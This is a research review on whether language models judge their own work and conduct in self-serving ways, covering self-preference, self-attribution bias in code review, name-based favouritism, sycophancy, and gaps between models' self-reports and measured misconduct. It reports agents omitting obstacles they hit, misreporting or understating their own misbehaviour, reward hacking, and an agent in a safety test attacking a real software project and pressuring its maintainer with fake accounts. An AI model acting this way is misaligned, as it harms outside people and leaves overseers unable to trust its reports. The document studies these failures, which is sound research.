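*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested how well five models, without training for the task, predicted whether each of five models would answer questions correctly. Models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than other models were. This agrees with the small differences in the earlier Anthropic study, and suggests that a model's estimates mostly reflect how difficult a question looks. But the study measured how good the predictions were, not whom the errors favoured, so a model with no special knowledge of itself could still be biased in its own favour.

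Kaddour and colleagues had models judge their own and each other's patches on 25 examples. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which they interpret as self-preference. But Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%, so both judges rated GPT's patches higher, by 23 and 19 points. GPT also succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so the judges may have been recognising better work. Even if self-preference were real, it would not explain most of the overconfidence, because Gemini was at least as generous to GPT's patches as to its own.

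There is even less evidence on whether approval training causes overconfidence. Barkan's and Kaddour's results cannot show this, because neither compared a model with a version that had skipped approval training. The Anthropic study used base models and found mostly underconfidence on unfamiliar tasks. But those models gave their estimates through an added component trained on records of their performance, whereas the newer models answered in words.

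### Leaving out an obstacle

An agent can mislead a user about its work without overestimating its chances of success. In "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

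Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise four files, one of which is missing. If the agent predicts a 90% chance of producing a complete summary before it looks, it has made a bad estimate. If it summarises the three files it finds and doesn't mention the missing one, it has made an omission, though it might still answer accurately if the user asked how likely the summary was to be complete. Calibration studies would not detect this omission because they measure the probabilities an agent gives when asked, not what it chooses to report. An agent could also mention every obstacle it met and still be far too confident that it had overcome them.

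Ignorance is less likely to explain omissions than to explain bad estimates, because the agent has met the obstacle and the transcript usually records it. The agent could still have lost track of the obstacle during a long task, or treated it as a detail the user would not want. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the agent did not firmly believe that nothing had gone wrong, but the instructions may have prompted it to check again, as may also happen when agents admit unfinished work after being asked. A later task that depended on the missing file would help show whether the agent had kept the information it left out.

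## How models judge their own work and their own name

Researchers can test whether a model is more lenient towards itself than towards others by showing it the same piece of work as its own and as someone else's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In the baseline condition, the researchers put a code patch in the user's turn of a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In another condition, they put the same patch in the assistant's previous turn, as if the model had just written it, before asking for a rating. In a third, the model wrote a patch and rated it in a single reply. The researchers also varied who had actually written the patch.

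Models tended to rate the same work as more correct and less risky when it appeared as their own. The researchers checked the correctness ratings against each patch's test results. When the patch was in the user's turn, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the assistant's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. Given one working and one failing patch, the ratings would put them in the wrong order about once in 100 times in the first case, 8 times in the second and 11 in the third.

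These figures come from a comparison involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, not an average of all ten models. The baseline is also surprisingly good, since the models Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell good finished patches from bad ones. The patches in this study were probably much easier to judge.

The ratings distinguished working patches from failing ones less well because they rose more for failing patches. This could partly be a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 has little room to score higher. But the leniency also affected judgements of safety. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large changes in the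 opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

The model could detect the fault when a user presented the same patch, so ignorance cannot explain these results. It had the relevant evidence in both cases but handled it differently, which resembles Mele's second condition for self-deception. The bias showed no consistent change when the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code.

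### Why position matters more than a stated author

Simply telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. The researchers left insecure patches in the user's turn and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 across these conditions. Ratings changed much more when the patch was in the assistant's turn and the model had actually written it.

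Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment in people, who may keep investing in a failing project because they started it. On this view, producing the patch biases the model's later judgement of it. The comparison describes the pattern well, but it does not identify what inside the network causes the bias.

Familiarity is another possible cause. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, as their own text usually is. But the patch is the same text in both positions, so familiarity with the wording should raise both ratings. Familiarity could still contribute if a patch is more predictable in the model's own turn than in a user's message.

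The model may also be keeping its answer consistent with the preceding text. People seldom hand over work and then call it dangerous, so a harsh rating would be an unusual continuation of a conversation in which the assistant has just submitted the patch. It would be less unusual if the user's message merely said "you wrote this". However, this explanation predicts leniency towards anything in the assistant's turn, and in the coding tests the bias often disappeared when another model had written the patch. The explanation therefore works only with the further assumption that models recognise code unlike their own.

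Simple consistency is a weaker explanation for the results of a test with essays on ethical questions. The models had not written the essays. When the essays were presented as their own, three of the ten models judged them less harmful, by up to 0.74 points, but seven judged them more harmful, by up to 2.42 points. Models may have learned to disown text that looks harmful, which would work against any pressure to be consistent.

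The coding results meet the test of direction and come closer to meeting the test of self-specificity than any of the studies of success forecasts. They only partly meet the test of belief. Approving a patch is a decision, but the researchers asked only for a recommendation, and a model that had noticed the fault and concealed it would have made the same recommendation. To distinguish concealment from a mistaken belief, researchers could look for signs of the fault in the model's internal activity, or give the model a later task that would fail if the patch were bad.

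### Models as judges of competing answers

Language models that judge which of two answers is better tend to favour their own, which is called self-preference. This differs from the bias in Khullar's experiment because the judge compares two different texts, and its own may deserve to win. Researchers have looked for favouritism that remains after they allow for quality. Khullar and colleagues cite a study by Chen and collaborators, who used questions with checkable answers and found that self-preference causes errors disproportionately when the judge itself is wrong. Spiliopoulou and collaborators found that judges also favour models from their own family.

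Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked GPT-4's preference for its own text to its ability to recognise that text. This could mean that GPT-4 favours an answer because the answer is its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) point out that the evidence is correlational and suggest that a model may instead write in a certain style because it considers that style good. It would then recognise its own text and prefer it for the style, without favouring itself.

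Tsui and collaborators came closer to separating the two explanations. They found that models corrected errors from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. A preference for a certain style would not explain this difference.

### A preference for an assigned name

Lehr and colleagues tested models' reactions to names alone, without any text to judge. They ran 72 experiments on eight widely used models, with about 41,000 queries in total. In the main task, they gave a model a list of words such as "peace", "smart", "agony" and "failure", and asked it to write one of two names after each, such as GPT or Gemini. A pairing counted as self-preferential if the model matched its own name with a good word or its rival's name with a bad one. A model with no preference would make self-preferential pairings 50% of the time.

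On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used it through OpenAI's programming interface. Unlike the interface, the website starts each conversation with a hidden instruction that names the model. Without that instruction, GPT-4o routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was.

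The researchers could therefore choose the model's identity by adding one line. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's pairings that favoured GPT.

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| It was ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| It was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference followed the assigned name almost completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less when the researchers told it that it was GPT, with its score in its own favour falling from 99% to 56%. Four other models, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, scored between 64% and 99% under their true names and between 6% and 61% under a rival's name.

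GPT-4o was the same network in every row of the table, with the same abilities and faults. If its preference had come from knowledge of itself, or even from a mistaken opinion of its own abilities, a false name should not have reversed it. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Kingo, a model they had invented. GPT-4o could not have learned anything good about Kingo, yet 99.9% of its pairings favoured Kingo over GPT. Lehr and colleagues conclude that these models associate "me" with "good" and apply the association to whatever they take themselves to be. Even without a name, both GPT-4o and Gemini preferred words such as "me" and "myself" to words such as "them".

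The association also influenced judgements with more at stake. The models rated job candidates who praised one language model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option connected with their assigned identity, though the differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

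These results are evidence of a favourable attitude, but not clearly of a false belief. Pairing "peace" with GPT and "agony" with Gemini is not a factual error, so the word task does not strictly meet the test of direction. The preference is specific to the self, but the instruction determines which model that is. The preference also appears in ratings of candidates and software, so it extends beyond word association. This is only weak evidence of belief, because the models never had to rely on their ratings. Trivers's theory concerns people who are wrong about their own qualities, whereas a model that attached good words to any name it was given could reach the same flattering conclusions without any opinion of its actual qualities.

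### Is the model playing a role?

The instruction "You are ChatGPT" may lead the model to act as someone called ChatGPT would. In one printed example, GPT-4o said it had based its pairings partly on each model's "general perceived brand persona". That sounds more like role-play than self-regard, although a model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong.

To test this objection, Lehr and colleagues told the models to be neutral in one experiment and to be neutral and unbiased in another. They reasoned that a model playing a role would switch to the role of an unbiased assistant. Gemini's preference for its own name did not change significantly. GPT-4o's score under its true name fell from 94.3% to 85.5% with the first instruction and 83.5% with the second. GPT-4o also refused to answer 91 of 480 queries with the first instruction and 65 of 480 with the second.

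Measured by Cohen's d, the effect for GPT-4o nearly halved, from 2.10 to 1.15 and 1.07, but remained large. Cohen's d here is the distance from an even split divided by the spread of the scores. The researchers nonetheless describe the improvement as slight. The refusals also suggest that the model sometimes recognised that the task invited bias.

Even if a model failed completely to become neutral, it might still be role-playing. It could be playing a ChatGPT that is loyal to its brand while believing it is being fair. It could also be bad at following instructions about bias for reasons unrelated to roles. The preference for "me" when no name is given is not decisive either, because developers have already trained these models to speak as a helpful assistant. The best support for the researchers' view is Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's finding that a plain instruction seemed to change what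 Gemini took itself to be, whereas a theatrical scenario only gave it a role.

### Attitudes that follow an essay

People sometimes change their opinions to match something they have done. Psychologists attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views, and find that the change is larger when people think they acted freely. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o showed the same pattern. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution. The researchers then asked it four questions about Putin, telling it to disregard the essay and give its true perceptions.

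The main experiment had 900 trials. For half of the essays, the researchers told the model which kind to write. For the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives the model's average opinion of Putin in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | After an order | After an apparent free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
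| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the neutral essay, the favourable essay had an effect of d = 2.01 when the model was ordered to write it and 2.75 when it was offered a choice. For the critical essay, the effects were 1.37 and 1.83. The direct difference between choice and orders was d = 0.98 for favourable essays but only 0.25 for critical ones, partly because offering a choice slightly raised the model's opinion of Putin regardless of the essay. Measured from the neutral essays, choice increased the shift by about 0.29 standard deviations in one direction and 0.27 in the other, or roughly a third.

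About three quarters of the shift therefore occurred without choice, whereas in people an order usually produces little change. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may come from the model continuing in the tone of the text already in the conversation, but they argue that this would not explain the additional effect of choice. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays to check whether the model wrote more persuasively when it could choose. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

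Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that none of this requires the model to have a self. They ran three versions of the first, smaller experiment, each comparing essays written by the model with essays supplied by the user. In both cases, the model's opinion of Putin shifted toward the essay's position. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered that new data invalidated this evidence, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance.

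The repeated experiments weaken the argument that a model's change of opinion after writing shows attachment to its own work. They are not a failed replication of the choice effect, because they did not compare choices with orders. Cummins and colleagues also note that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output, and an offer of a choice is worded differently from an order. Testing many wordings of each would show whether the idea of choice matters or only the phrasing.

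The experiment cannot meet the test of direction, because an opinion about Putin does not flatter GPT-4o. It also does not meet the test of self-specificity, because it did not compare the model's own choice with another's. The ratings came too soon after the essay, in the same conversation, to establish a belief. The study still has some relevance, because if a model's judgements shift towards whatever it has just argued, it could come to defend its work without any particular tendency to favour itself.

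### Attachment to a first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how models revise their answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave Gemma advice from a fictitious language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and let Gemma answer again. Because the adviser was fictitious, the researchers could decide what it said. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

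Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser offered no opinion, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its first answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer gave it no new information about the city.

On an easy task about even numbers, the researchers sometimes showed Gemma a wrong answer in place of its correct first answer. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer displayed.

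Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. The attachment disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is unusually direct evidence that the attachment is specific to a model's own answers. Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship hardly matters, but they tested a different manipulation, adding a claim of authorship to code that a user had presented. A model may not become more lenient toward someone else's work when told that it wrote it, even if it becomes less attached to its own work when told that another model wrote it.

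Gemma was also too ready to yield to criticism. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ chooses the other option. The correct new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep the answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a change of that size would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.10 times as far as it should have.

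Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%. Showing Gemma its first answer reduced its rate of switching under opposing advice from 85.0% to 39.2%. But after accounting for the effect of seeing that answer, the researchers found that Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it should have.

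A model that firmly overrated its own competence would not show this combination, because it should discount criticism. The model's attachment to a visible answer meets the test of direction, but its response to criticism is the opposite of self-serving. The experiment also offers some evidence on belief, since the model's confidence predicted whether it would change its answer. However, that confidence was about a city's latitude, and being wrong had no consequences for the model.

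### What training might contribute

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models too deferential, but they did not test models without it. In their experiment, the criticism came from another model rather than the user, and simple sycophancy should also have exaggerated the effect of supporting advice. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that, to a first approximation, preference training increases agreement with users if the starting model's answers that endorse a user's belief receive a higher average reward than its other answers. Raters' biased choices can create this gap. Training on approval could therefore make a model abandon a correct answer when a user objects, which is the opposite of teaching it to overrate itself.

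The experiments on code, names, essays and first answers do not isolate approval training as a cause of self-favouring judgements either, because they only varied the conversations given to already trained models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, and both then showed less self-preference as judges, though some remained. This suggests that self-preference partly reflects differences in how models learn to write and judge. But this training did not reward the models for approval, so the result does not show how approval training would affect self-preference.

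A more direct experiment could use the successive versions of OLMo that Macar and colleagues studied. Each version would rate the same faulty patches twice, first when they appear in the user's turn and then when they appear as its own earlier work. If approval causes the leniency, the difference between the two ratings should grow after preference training, but not in a copy trained on shuffled preferences.

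## What models say about their own conduct and alignment

A model's claims about its own conduct, such as "I would never lie under pressure", are harder to check than its claims about code. Researchers look for flattering errors by comparing a model's description of itself with its behaviour or with its description of other models.

### Personality questionnaires

Early evidence came from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, in which Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire designed for people. It measures the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four traits. The researchers varied how many questions a model saw at once and started a new session for each batch. These are GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale.

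| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it. All eight models moved in the desirable direction, but by very different amounts. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2 by only 0.18.

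Salecha and colleagues think the models adjust their answers when they can infer that someone is assessing them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five questions to recognise a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Agreeing with every statement would also raise some scores, but this cannot be the whole cause, because reversing the wording of every item only halved the shift in scores.

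The shift is hard to call an error because nobody knows GPT-4's true level of extraversion, if it has one. Its answers when asked one question at a time may be no more accurate than its answers when asked twenty together. Salecha and colleagues also left open whether preference training contributes to the bias.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) reduced this bias by making models choose the more accurate of two statements about different traits. The statements sounded almost equally desirable, so models could not claim every good quality. Nine models each played 50 invented people, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress shifted the results significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait when models rated statements one by one, but in only 4 when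 they chose between matched pairs.

The pairs measured the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, although most correlations with the intended profiles were still at least 0.5. The models in the experiment were playing someone else and faked because they were asked to, so the results show that the format resists deliberate faking. Models may still distort descriptions of themselves in other ways when nobody has told them to.

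### Comparing self-reports with behaviour

Researchers can't tell whether a self-description is wrong without measuring the behaviour it describes. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine evaluations and nine models from six companies. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, appear both with and without written reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

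The evaluations cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking, misuse of tools under pressure, and lying under pressure. Two more use a simulated airline help desk to measure how often an agent breaks company policy and how often it passes a customer to a human. The last places a model in scenarios that give it an incentive to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

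Each evaluation has several conditions, which in the sycophancy evaluation are academic subjects such as law. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, a user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. They also describe the situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. The model's score is the correlation between its predictions and its measured rates across all conditions. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, which counts as a score of zero because identical predictions do not distinguish between subjects.

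A positive correlation alone would not show self-knowledge, since a model might know which subjects make any assistant give way. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and tested how well they could predict a model's behaviour without asking it anything. The table gives average correlations.

| Information used | Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
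|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
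| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Their average | +0.53 |

Direct self-reports barely predicted behaviour. Predictions improved when the model saw the exact items, but they were no better when it was asked about itself than about agents in general. Its answers also predicted other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as its own (+0.27). A model's own record helped an outside model predict its behaviour more than it helped the model itself.

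A lack of distinctive behaviour to predict could explain the models' poor self-predictions on only some evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour could not be explained by the average of the other models. The share was about 4% for factual knowledge, where all models find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for airline policy. Poor self-prediction is therefore more informative for airline policy, but behaviour there is also harder to predict, because the model sees only the start of a long interaction and must forecast the rest.

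On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the leading models' self-reports were no better than those of smaller models. The difference was +0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general description of AI assistants from text and repeat it in the first person.

### A better opinion of itself than of others

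The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted less misconduct. In the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models' predictions for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for agents in general (95% confidence interval 11 to 19). The difference was 9 points when models could see the exact items. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, predictions were 7 points higher for the model itself. There was no effect for demographic bias, where neither direction was flattering.

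The next table shows how far both kinds of prediction were from the model's own measured rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the prediction was too low.

| Evaluation | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Misuse under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
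| Blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |
| Factual knowledge | −8 | −15 |

In all six misconduct evaluations, the models behaved worse than they predicted, which is the direction of a self-serving bias. On knowledge, the models underrated their own accuracy, so the error was not self-serving, though they were less pessimistic about themselves than about others. Reward hacking is also unusual, because the models' predictions about themselves were nearly right on average. Most of the difference between their predictions for themselves and for others came from expecting other agents to cheat far more than the models themselves did.

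The difference between the two columns is evidence of self-specificity. Any one model could be right that it behaves better than most, but the models in a group cannot all behave better than the group's average. This argument holds only if the nine models are typical of "capable AI agents in general". A model that took the phrase to include carelessly trained systems could reasonably expect worse behaviour from them.

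Another experiment in the study further weakens the evidence. Blandfort and Pawar asked six models about each of the six by name. On misuse under pressure, every model gave the same flat denial about itself and its competitors. At least on this evaluation, the leniency seems to extend to any named assistant. By contrast, the models that Lehr and colleagues tested strongly preferred their own names to a rival's.

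It is less clear that the models believe their predictions. They seem to answer somewhat like a person who says "I would never take a bribe", who may be stating a principle without having estimated the odds. In a follow-up with smaller models, 72% of answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same questions were about a typical AI assistant. A model could answer "I would not" about itself, yet predict that a typical assistant would certainly give in because it "will heavily weight the user's confidence".

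The answers also depended on how bad the behaviour sounded. Given a vague description, one Gemini model predicted that it would reward hack 75% of the time on average. Its prediction fell to zero when the description made clear that reward hacking meant choosing a wrong answer for points. If the model had a settled belief about its own conduct, its prediction should not have changed so much, although it may not have understood the vague description.

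Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the models were hiding accurate knowledge of their own behaviour, using a survey research method that avoids direct admissions. A model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in. Comparing its totals for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour gives an estimate for that behaviour. The estimates had an average correlation of zero with what the models did. This counts against the idea that they were hiding accurate knowledge, but the test covered only the six smaller models and four evaluations, and Blandfort and Pawar accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. The best evidence of belief would be a decision that relied on the model's prediction, and no model had to make one.

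The study also leaves the cause open, because it did not compare the models with versions that had not been trained on human approval. Raters may have rewarded statements such as "I would not". The models could also have learned to make such statements from text in which AI assistants describe themselves as honest and harmless.

The comparison between models' predictions about themselves and about agents in general also needs repeating because Blandfort and Pawar added it after seeing the results. They call it descriptive. Before scoring their final data, they had written down 13 expected results, of which nine held, one held in part and three failed. They correctly expected that models would understate their misconduct. The comparison's narrow confidence interval makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not account for other comparisons they might have chosen.

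### Models that learn to behave badly

If models mostly repeat a general picture of AI assistants when they describe themselves, a model that starts to behave badly should still describe itself as good. Researchers can test this with emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found the opposite. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they asked the models 320 provocative questions, ten times each, and kept the most harmful answer to every question. They also asked the models to rate themselves on scales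 such as aligned to misaligned, without showing them any examples of their behaviour.

Self-assessed harmfulness correlated with actual harmfulness at 0.79 across 15 versions of the models, so the models were not simply reciting a favourable description. However, retraining improved their self-descriptions more than their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-assessed harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The gap was mainly in the two smaller model sizes. The scores are not strictly comparable, because actual harmfulness reflects the worst of ten answers and self-assessed harmfulness reflects the model's general view of itself.

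Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found models whose self-descriptions on one test completely contradicted their behaviour. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Each copy then read descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and said which it resembled more in its values and typical behaviour.

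| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The copies trained on code, security and law called themselves aligned in every run. A similar division appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, where the copies trained on the same three kinds of data chose the aligned description 86% to 99% of the time. However, the Qwen copies reported some misalignment when they rated themselves directly. They scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

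Scoring each question by the worst of ten attempts may also make the models' claims look more mistaken than they are. A model that answers every question harmfully 10% of the time would give at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% of questions. The copy trained on insecure code could therefore be harmless most of the time, and correct to say that its typical behaviour resembled the aligned system's. By the same calculation, the copy trained on security advice must give harmful answers at least 30% of the time, so its claim is harder to defend.

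Weckauff and colleagues also showed each copy one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. In each pair, one answer was harmful and the other harmless, and either could be the copy's own. The copies trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked their own harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time. The copy trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time.

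The copy could appear to disown bad behaviour without recognising which answers were its own. A model that always picked the more harmless of two answers as its own would score 100% on its harmless answers and 0% on its harmful ones. The experiment therefore confirms that the copy presents itself as harmless, but provides little information about whether it has any evidence to the contrary.

The researchers looked for that evidence in the models' internal activity. They found one direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separated "misaligned" self-assessments from "aligned" ones. In all six copies the two directions were nearly at right angles, and a probe trained to detect one did not reliably detect the other. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model can therefore become harmful without changing how it describes itself. But two unrelated directions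 in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost always be nearly at right angles. The three copies that described themselves as misaligned also had the same arrangement, so it cannot explain why the other three did not.

This case matters most for the test of cause, because Weckauff and colleagues trained the copies only to imitate examples and never rewarded them for describing themselves well. A large gap between conduct and self-description can therefore develop without approval training. The simplest explanation is that the new examples changed the model's behaviour but left most of its old self-description in place, which would make the gap a form of ignorance. The starting model was already a trained assistant, so earlier approval training may have helped to shape the old self-description, but it did not create the gap.

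Even accurate self-descriptions may not come from self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to play a malicious character could call itself misaligned because such a character would. It could then describe its behaviour correctly without using any information about that behaviour.

### An attack during a safety test

A model's conduct can be hard to compare with its description of itself, as one incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute tests what models can do with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. In July 2026 its staff discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had been targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,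 Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models took 19 such actions against outsiders. The institute was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examined why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on).

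Uncertainty about what the agent understood affects how to judge such a model's statements about itself. Suppose it says it would never attack a real person. If it thought the software project was part of a fictional test, it could be sincere, and the attack would reflect a mistake about its situation. If it knew the project was real, the statement would be false.

An attack alone is not evidence of self-deception, because it does not show how the model judges its own conduct. Researchers could ask the model how often it would attack in this way, then compare its prediction with its behaviour in further tests. If it predicted that it would refuse but attacked anyway, its error would resemble those that Blandfort and Pawar found.

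### Training models to report on themselves

Developers might correct such errors by training models to describe themselves accurately. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They measured how much each model's answers to questions about its behaviour depended on whether "yes" or "no" was the affirmative answer, and trained it to predict how often it would say yes. On new categories of question, the correlation between Llama's predicted and actual bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

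The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. After training, one Qwen model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that would change the model again. The changes were small in some models, and Gemma's predictions fitted its old and new behaviour equally well after one round.

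The models learned something narrow. Using the method of Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict details of their next answer, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that the computation that produces the next answer already contains the information needed to predict it. On this account, a model can only memorise its rate of lying across many situations as a fact, because no single computation contains that rate.

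Weckauff and colleagues cite two other groups that train models to admit what they have done. Manas Joglekar and collaborators train a model to produce a separate "confession", and Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan found that self-report training carried over to admitting hidden objectives. Such admissions are a more promising target for training than a general rate of misconduct, because a model that is pursuing a hidden objective has information about it, and one that has just skipped a step may still have the evidence in its transcript. Confession training could therefore work well against lies and omissions, such as an agent's failure to report a missing file.

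Rewarding a model for admitting faults is less likely to correct a sincere false belief than a knowing denial, because a model that believes its code works has no fault to report. Such training might therefore help distinguish the two. If a model begins to admit faults it used to deny, and does so more often when the faults are real, it probably had some information about them before. Researchers would also need to count false confessions, since a model could earn credit by admitting to everything.

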